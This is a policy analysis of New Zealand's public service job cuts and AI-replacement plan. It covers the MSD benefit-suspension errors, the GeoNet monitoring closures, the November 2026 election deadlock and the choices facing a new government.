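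### Britain's cuts after 2010

Britain made a deeper cut and kept it for longer. David Cameron's coalition government took office in 2010 and reduced the civil service by more than a fifth in six years. Headcount has risen every year since 2016 and is now at its highest since 2005, according to *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* (Markson, 2026).

| Date | British civil service (FTE) |
|---|---|
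| 2010 | roughly 490,000 |
| 2016 | about 385,000 |
| June 2024 | 513,000 |
| March 2026 | 524,000 |

Markson attributes much of the regrowth to Covid and to Brexit, which gave Britain work that the European Union had done, so the regrowth does not prove that Cameron's government removed people it needed. Taxpayers also paid fewer salaries for several years. But the civil service did not stay smaller, and later attempts to reduce it failed.

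Ministers in Britain and New Zealand have found it easier to set a limit on staff numbers than to give up the work those staff do. Britain's tax department received £1.7 billion to pay for 5,500 more compliance staff and 2,400 more debt management staff, and its workforce grew from 65,995 in June 2025 to 69,400 in March 2026. The British Ministry of Justice has been hiring probation officers. New Zealand's government has likewise added tax investigators and prison officers while promising a smaller total workforce.

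### Dependence on AI suppliers

Suppose a department buys software to process applications and then cuts the team that used to do this work. If the supplier doubles its price or the software fails, the department has nobody left to do the work by hand. Allen and colleagues warn that AI companies could in effect become "the new public service".

Price may be a smaller part of this risk than the loss of a fallback, which is harder to estimate in dollars. Even if a $500 licence tripled in price, buying one for each of 55,000 employees would cost $82.5 million a year, less than a tenth of the $892 million that agencies are due to save in 2028/29. This comparison may not hold for AI agents that work for long periods, which could cost far more than an ordinary licence.

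In July 2026 the Civil Defence website crashed during a tsunami alert after an earthquake in Fiordland (Pennington, 2026, *Civil Defence website crash during tsunami alert due to third-party problems*). The National Emergency Management Agency told its minister, Mark Mitchell, that it had tested the site extensively over the previous year. Problems with outside services, including the firewall, still brought it down. No AI supplier was involved, but the case shows that an agency can test its own system thoroughly and still depend on parts it does not control.

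Cutting technical staff can increase that dependence. A report on planned technology cuts at Health New Zealand warned that clinicians would wait longer for support and that small regional hospitals would suffer most, according to Scoop's *Risks To Patients Of Health IT Cuts Laid Bare In Explosive Report*. Health New Zealand is outside the staff target and the report was a forecast, but core departments face a similar choice when they shrink the teams that maintain their systems.

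The government's answer is to buy centrally, which should give it more bargaining power than 39 agencies have separately. That could hold prices down, but more agencies would then rely on the same supplier. A price rise could remain hidden in agencies' operating budgets. To find it, the government would need to publish yearly payments to each major supplier and the hours that important systems were out of service.

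### Why thousands of people lost benefit payments

The clearest recent case of wrong decisions comes from the Ministry of Social Development (MSD). The PSA union says the loss of hundreds of jobs there led to 6,270 pensioners missing their Winter Energy Payments and 14,450 people having other benefits wrongly cut. The ministry puts the number of pensioners at 16,270, so the union appears to have dropped a digit. The 14,450 matches the ministry's count of 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 receiving extra help, such as support with rent.

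Both failures came from the law on yearly benefit checks, which took effect on 2 March 2026 and covers about 330,000 clients a year. In MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), chief executive Debbie Power gave separate explanations for the two groups.

The pensioners lost money because officials left a protective clause out of the law. The officials had assumed that the checks would not affect Winter Energy Payments for people on state or veterans' pensions. Staff who suspended those payments were following the law as Parliament had passed it. More staff would not have changed the rule, though people with more time might have noticed the omission earlier.

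The other suspensions came from a backlog. The ministry had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80% did, so staff had to assess more than twice the expected share of replies. They had still more work because fewer people than expected used the online form and a fault stopped email alerts from reaching clients. Some people who returned their forms on time lost payments because nobody had processed the forms.

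Staffing mattered to the backlog, since the ministry assigned more people to clear it. It is much less certain that job cuts caused the shortage. The ministry had 8,808 staff in June 2024 and 8,914 that December, and it added more than 200 in the year to June 2026. It may have lost people before June 2024, and these totals do not show how many employees process forms. The PSA's *Voluntary redundancies at MSD will make it harder for clients and communities* describes case managers who were already struggling with growing workloads, but the only cause the ministry has established is a bad forecast of the work.

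The failures began before Willis announced the 8,700 job cuts, and ministers spared the ministry from the 2% budget cut in July, so the job cuts cannot be blamed for them either. But the failures suggest what could happen if a department cuts staff based on an optimistic forecast. When the government introduced the law, it said that automated decisions would free up front-line staff, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). Instead, in the first months, the checks produced more work than the staff could handle. The ministry expects the checks to take less time once its records are more up to date, and next year's figures can be used to test this.

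The ministry was also slow to act on what its own staff knew. On 30 April, two days after the season's payments began, an employee asked why pensioners were losing theirs, but senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026). Front-line staff and clients kept raising the problem during those 15 weeks. Managers told them that the system was working as the law required, which the ministry's reviewer called "technically correct".

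Luxon and Upston both told Parliament in August that no benefits had been cut, shortly before the ministry confirmed wrongful suspensions. The ministry had no ready count of its mistakes, so staff had to examine 51,000 files individually to count them. If each file took ten minutes, the work would take five people about a year.

The ministry repaid about $2.5 million to people caught in the backlog. Main-benefit clients received an average of $390, and one was owed almost $3,000. Others lost nothing because staff fixed the suspension before their next payment was due. Upston accepted responsibility, according to the Otago Daily Times' *'I accept responsibility'*. The ministry apologised but said it could not legally pay compensation, so clients had to cover any late fees or borrowing costs themselves.

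### Why the earthquake monitoring centre closed

The National Geohazards Monitoring Centre provides stronger evidence against staff cuts. Its analysts watch around the clock for earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanic eruptions and landslides as part of GeoNet, the country's hazard-monitoring system. The centre opened in December 2018, according to GeoNet's *24/7 Monitoring*. It closed for eight hours on the afternoon and evening of 9 October 2026, and another eight overnight on 12 October.

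In News Wire's *GeoNet quake and tsunami monitoring centre closes for eight hours* (2026), Bruce Girdwood, who manages the centre's operations, said the centre had too few staff to operate safely during the first closure. Automatic detection continued and specialists remained on call. But analysts were not checking every event as it happened, so the website could have shown earthquakes in the wrong place. GeoNet recorded no moderately felt earthquakes during that shift.

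In this case, the operator confirmed the staff shortage, and the link to funding is also well documented. In April 2024 the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) warned that about $25 million a year would mean moving from constant human monitoring to automated monitoring. The emergency agency thought this would create an "unacceptable additional life safety risk", according to MBIE's *Meeting with Minister of Finance about Geohazard funding* (2024).

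The government chose to lower the funding in steps.

| Year | Geohazard funding ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 31.8 |
| 2024/25 | 30.8 |
| 2025/26 | 26.1 |
| 2026/27 | 26.1 |
| 2027/28 onwards | 24.1 |

The starting figure, which excludes $11 million from other sources, comes from MBIE's *Sustainable arrangements for GeoNet and the National Seismic Hazard Model*. The other figures come from MBIE's *Implications of Budget 2024 funding for Geohazards data, information and monitoring services* (2024). PSA's *Geohazard centre goes dark again* (2026) states that funding has fallen by a third to $24 million, but MBIE's figures put it at 18% below its 2023/24 level now and 24% below from July 2027.

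GNS Science, which ran the centre until it became part of Earth Sciences New Zealand, decided in 2024 to cut a quarter of the 20 analysts. Its chief executive, Chelydra Percy, said the changes to GeoNet were "in line with reduced funding". She also wanted to improve the organisation's finances, and GNS had told staff that its results were inconsistent and its revenue likely to fall. The government's funding decision was an important cause of the cuts, but probably not the only one.

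Fleur Fitzsimons of the PSA predicted the closures in June 2025. Analysts worked in teams of four that would shrink to three, and every shift needed at least two people. Losing one person has a larger effect than it sounds. Suppose each analyst has a 5% chance of being absent on any shift, independently of the others, and nobody can be called in.

| Team size | Absences that close the centre | Chance per shift |
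|---|---|---|
| Four | Three or more | about 1 in 2,080 |
| Three | Two or more | about 1 in 140 |

In this example, a 25% cut in staff makes a closure about 15 times as likely. Managers can reduce the risk by calling in people from other teams, but a smaller workforce has fewer people to call in. A service that must run all night needs some staff who seem spare, and budget reviewers can easily mistake them for waste.

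Emergency officials also warned in an October 2024 memo that the restructure and limited funding presented "significant risks" to life safety services, the NZ Herald reported. Mitchell replied that his agency was working with GNS to make sure that GeoNet had appropriate resources. The centre is outside the core public service, so the 55,000 target did not cause its closures. They followed a similar kind of cut, which ministers had been specifically warned about.

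### Work passed to the public

Some savings move work to people outside government. In September 2026 the Department of Internal Affairs proposed merging 16 local service centres into three hubs in Auckland, Wellington and Christchurch. The proposal would cut the number of advisers who help community groups apply for grants from 70 to 40, according to the PSA's *Community groups, rural Māori communities hit hard by brutal Govt cuts* (2026). The whole team would lose a net 28 of its 116 roles.

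At the average public service salary, those 28 roles cost about $2.9 million a year. A marae committee or rural sports club that now meets a local adviser would have to phone a distant office, use a website or pay someone to write its application. Groups with experienced volunteers might manage easily, but others could miss out on funding, and the department would not record that loss as a cost.

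The union is describing a proposal, so there is no evidence yet of longer waits or fewer successful applications. Ministers argue in general that digital services save people time, and that will be true for many routine tasks. The department could show who gains and who loses from this change by publishing applications and grants by region before and after it. A fall in applications from Northland or the West Coast, for instance, would be an early sign that groups there had given up applying.

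### Which figures to watch

The PSA wants a law requiring agencies to pass a "public good test" before a major restructure. Agencies would have to assess the effects on services, staff skills, safety, disadvantaged groups and obligations to Māori under the Treaty of Waitangi. This would make them write down the likely harm in advance, but it would not have prevented either of the failures the union cites. Ministers reduced GeoNet's funding after officials had described the risk, and the benefit errors came from a new law and a poor forecast, not a restructure.

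Regular measurement would catch more of these problems, provided agencies publish figures from before the 5% budget cut in July 2027 for comparison. Each figure can be misleading on its own. Appeals may fall because decisions have improved or because people have given up challenging them. If staff numbers fall while the other measures hold steady or improve, the public service has probably become more efficient.

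| Measure | Latest value | Sign of a hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Core public service staff | 63,912 FTE in June 2026 | Staff move to bodies outside the count |
| Contractors and consultants | 6.3% of operating workforce spending in 2025/26; $655 million on Poole's wider figure | Spending rises as employees leave |
| Waiting times | No single figure for all departments; MSD cleared its review backlog in mid-August 2026 | People wait longer for a decision |
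| Error rates | No single figure for all departments; 14,450 people wrongly suspended in about 137,000 MSD reviews, or 10.5% | Errors rise, or agencies find them only by checking old files |
| Appeals | No single figure for all departments; MSD's new automated reviews began in July 2026 | More people win their challenges, or fewer people with errors challenge them |
| Service closures | 16 hours without live geohazard monitoring in October 2026 | Closures become more frequent |

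## Deciding the plan's future after the November 2026 election

The coalition that adopted the plan lost its majority in the official count on 27 November 2026. It had 67 seats on election night. Special votes, cast by people overseas or outside their home electorate, reduced that to 65 of 130, one short of a majority, according to News Wire's *Final New Zealand election count leaves the coalition one seat short* (2026).

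| Party | Seats | Party vote | Before the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 40 | 28.35% | In government |
| Labour | 36 | 29.88% | In opposition |
| Greens | 17 | 14.06% | In opposition |
| ACT | 13 | 10.54% | In government |
| New Zealand First | 12 | 9.60% | In government |
| Opportunity | 7 | 6.06% | Not in Parliament |
| Te Pāti Māori | 5 | 0.63% | In opposition |

Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) noted that Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori could not form a government even with the centrist Opportunity Party. The four parties would have 65 seats, the same as the coalition, and a tied vote fails in New Zealand's Parliament. The coalition has an easier path because it would win 65 to 58 if Opportunity's seven MPs abstained.

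A recount could still change this. Labour won the Wairarapa electorate by 81 votes, and RNZ expected National to ask for a recount. National already holds more electorates than its share of the party vote entitles it to, so winning Wairarapa would add a seat to Parliament and leave Labour's total unchanged. The coalition would then have 66 of 131 seats, a majority of one. But three recounts after the 2023 election changed no winners.

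### Where the parties stand on the cuts

National announced the target and has the most to lose by dropping it. ACT would prefer to go faster. Seymour said in May that the reduction was slower than the one his party had campaigned on. New Zealand First shares responsibility for the target because it was part of the government that adopted it, although Peters argued with Willis over whether the foreign ministry should face the budget cuts.

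Among the plan's opponents, the Greens have made the clearest promise. On 15 October, they announced at the PSA's Wellington office that they would reverse the plan to cut 8,700 jobs, the PSA said. They would also reverse the budget cuts behind the $2.4 billion saving, according to interest.co.nz's *Greens promise reversal of government's $2.4b public service cuts*. In the Green Party's *Luxon’s ‘DOGE style cuts’ will harm New Zealand*, public services spokesperson Francisco Hernandez objected to "arbitrary headcounts" and accused Willis of avoiding a debate about tax, which suggests the party would raise more revenue to pay for the reversal.

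Labour opposes the target but was slower to say what it would do about it. In a fiscal strategy released on 23 August, it called strong public services an investment in the country's future. The same day, PSA's *Labour urged to commit to rolling back public service cuts* (2026) asked the party for a clear promise to reverse the cuts, which suggests the strategy did not contain one. In October Labour said it would halt the restructure at MCERT, News Wire reported. That would stop one ministry from removing 400 roles but would not settle what happens to the national target or the budget cuts.

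The positions of Opportunity and Te Pāti Māori are less clear. Opportunity campaigned on five bottom lines for any governing deal: stronger competition powers, limits on lobbying and political donations, a ten-year health plan, an end to bottom trawling, and keeping the country's climate commitments. None concerns the size of the public service. Te Pāti Māori has a clear stake in the future of Māori-focused roles, but its five seats can affect the plan only if Opportunity votes against the coalition.

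### What voters think

The PSA commissioned a poll from the research firm Talbot Mills and published the result on 25 June, the day it launched a campaign to change the government. The union reported that 53% of New Zealanders rejected the plan to use AI to replace the work of some of the public servants who would lose their jobs.

The PSA also described the result as showing that most people do not believe AI can replace public service workers, which is a different opinion. Someone may think software could process a benefit application and still want a person to do it. The text of the union's statement does not include the poll question, so readers cannot tell which opinion was measured. It also omits the number of people polled. In a typical poll of 1,000 people, 53% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, making it at best a narrow majority. The other 47% may include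 many undecided people.

The election does not settle the question either. National's share of the party vote fell from 38.1% in 2023 to 28.35%, but ACT, which wanted faster cuts, won more seats than ever. The three parties that adopted the plan together received 48.5% of the party vote, compared with 43.9% for Labour and the Greens. People also had many other reasons for their choices.

### The coalition talks

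During the campaign, Luxon repeatedly ruled out working with Opportunity, but he changed his position after the vote. He met its leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November for talks that his office called constructive, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong* (2026). On 27 November he said the negotiations would take "as long as it takes", while Wong did not rule out another election, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026).

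The known disputes are mostly about other subjects. ACT campaigned on abolishing the Waitangi Tribunal, which Opportunity wants to leave alone. *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* (Chapman, 2026) also describes Opportunity's demand that Peters not be foreign minister and New Zealand First's refusal to work with Opportunity. Peters had said nothing in public since the final count. His party told its members that the next three months would be crucial, according to News Wire's *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin* (2026).

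Opportunity has some reason to raise the job cuts. *Kingmaker or spoiler?* (Oliver, 2026) reported that the party's support was concentrated in left-leaning Wellington electorates and that two-thirds of its voters wanted it to side with the left. Wellington has about two-fifths of the country's public servants, so many of the party's voters probably work for departments that would shrink, or know people who do. But asking for changes to the cuts would require the party to concede something else, and it has already promised to hold firm on five other subjects.

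Opportunity's influence will depend partly on the form of the deal. If it joins the government, its ministers will help decide whether to keep the target. If it abstains on confidence and supply, the votes that keep a government in office and fund it, the present coalition will keep control of Cabinet. Oliver quotes the political journalist Audrey Young, who thinks abstaining is the most workable choice for Opportunity. Abstaining would probably also change the public service plan the least.

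Seymour wants a government by Christmas. In 2023 the negotiations took three weeks from the final count, and Oliver thinks a fourth party makes a deal before the new year unlikely. The law sets no deadline for an agreement, but Parliament must meet by 14 January. Luxon is negotiating without Willis or Bishop, who helped him negotiate in 2023 and were the ministers most closely involved in the job cuts and the MCERT merger.

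### What officials may do in the caretaker period

A caretaker government keeps its full legal powers but limits how it uses them. Under the convention in the Cabinet Manual, ministers continue with ordinary business and put off significant decisions that would restrict the next government. If something cannot wait, they look for a temporary arrangement or consult other parties to make sure most MPs would support it. Once it is clear who will govern next, they follow the incoming government's wishes on such matters.

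Officials can generally continue to carry out policies that ministers settled before the election, but the convention calls for caution when the results would be hard to undo. Departments must therefore stay within their budgets, which were cut by 2% from July. They can leave vacancies unfilled, prepare advice and plan for several outcomes. Ministers should not approve a new round of mergers or lower the staff target during this period.

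Restructures are less clear-cut because chief executives make employment decisions independently of ministers. MCERT finished consulting its staff four days before the vote and was due to make final decisions in early December. The Public Service Commission proposed its cuts to the GDDA four days after the vote.

MCERT's case for going ahead is weaker than its budget problem suggests, because the $50 million a year it says it must save matches its two 5% budget cuts, which a new government could cancel. Waiting would leave staff uncertain for longer, but if the ministry went ahead, by April it would have abolished most of its permanent roles and appointed people to new ones. A new government could restore the money in a single Budget, but rebuilding the teams would take much longer.

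### The request to model a 15% cut

During the campaign, the Public Service Commission asked chief executives to prepare options for cutting their workforces by 15%. Tilo, citing The Post, reported that the options were due by mid-November but described this as weeks before polling day, which was actually 7 November. A deadline about a week after the vote makes more sense, because the Commission wanted the options ready for whichever government took office.

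The Commission asked for broad scenarios in which every department took an equal share of the cuts. It said it was not asking agencies to make decisions, and that the next government would have to set up a process if it kept the target. It declined to release its email to chief executives. Goldsmith knew about the request, and a spokesperson said the incoming government would make any decisions.

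Preparing options for an incoming government is normal work for officials, and it would be hard to judge the target without knowing what each department would give up. The union could fairly object that the exercise starts from the old government's policy. Modelling smaller cuts as well would give ministers a better idea of how much services would shrink with each extra thousand jobs cut.

A 15% cut from the June 2026 workforce would remove about 9,600 posts and leave 54,300, slightly below the target. Applying the same percentage to every department is a bigger problem, because Corrections, Oranga Tamariki and the Ministry of Education would together have to cut about 3,000 of those posts, even though most of their work is in prisons, schools and child protection. If ministers spared those three, scenarios based on 15% would understate the cuts to other departments.

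### The choices before a new government

Cabinet set the staff target, so a new Cabinet can keep, change or drop it without a vote in Parliament. Cabinet removed the previous cap in 2018. But Parliament must approve government spending every year.

| Decision | Who makes it | Does Parliament have to vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Change or drop the 55,000 target | Cabinet | No |
| Remove particular jobs | Chief executives | No |
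| Make or cancel the 5% budget cuts | Cabinet, through the Budget | Yes, on each year's spending |
| Create a department | Ministers, by an order that the governor-general signs | No |
| Abolish a department that has its own Act | Parliament | Yes |
| Remove the power to automate welfare decisions | Parliament | Yes |

A government that loses a vote on the Budget normally falls, so a party that promises to support or abstain on supply has little room to block the 5% cuts later. If Opportunity wants to change them, it has the most bargaining power before it signs an agreement.

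Each choice would have a different effect on the Budget, which already counts the savings from all three cuts. The estimates below cover the four years to June 2030 and assume any change starts in July 2027.

| Choice | Savings lost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Keep the target and the budget cuts | 0 |
| Delay only the staff target | 0 |
| Delay the staff target and both 5% cuts by two years | about 1,570 |
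| Keep the budget cuts and drop the staff target | 0 |
| Drop the staff target and both 5% cuts | about 1,970 |
| Drop the target and all three cuts | about 2,280 |

**Keeping the target** requires the least from ministers at first, because Cabinet's decision stands until someone changes it. But if the workforce is still at its June 2026 level in January 2027, departments will have two and a half years to remove 8,900 posts, or almost 3,600 a year. Ministers would need to turn the 15% scenarios into real plans within months and decide whether prisons and child protection must contribute. They would also need Parliament to pass a 2027 Budget that includes the first 5% cut.

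**Delaying the target to 2031**, as officials suggested in April, would slow the cuts to about 2,000 posts a year. Departments managed that rate in the first round of cuts but did not sustain it. The delay would give them more time to replace old computer systems and test AI before removing the staff who do the work now.

But moving only the staff deadline would help most departments very little. They would still lose 5% of their budgets in 2027 and again in 2028, and would probably have to cut jobs anyway. The change would mainly help departments that are exempt from the budget cuts. To give the others more time, ministers would also have to postpone the budget cuts, and either find about $1.6 billion elsewhere or accept smaller surpluses.

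**Keeping the budget cuts without the staff cap** is closest to what officials recommended. It would keep the $2.4 billion in savings, let Corrections hire prison officers without forcing cuts in another department, and give a new coalition partner a visible concession. Chief executives could save on property or contracts instead of cutting as many staff. The workforce might stay well above 55,000, which would disappoint ACT and anyone who wants a smaller public service for its own sake. Ministers would also need to watch spending on contractors.

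**Dropping both** would take one Cabinet decision on staff numbers, plus new money in the 2027 Budget. This is the Greens' policy, but no government that could carry it out looks likely to form unless the parties change their positions or the country votes again.

A change of government would not automatically undo what departments have already done. A new government could create a separate environment ministry by order, much as the last one created MCERT, but would need an Act to restore the old ministry's place in law. It could also keep using AI without setting a staff target. The PSA wants the job cuts reversed and AI used to make public servants more productive. A government that funded this would have to pay for the new systems without the savings from thousands of salaries.
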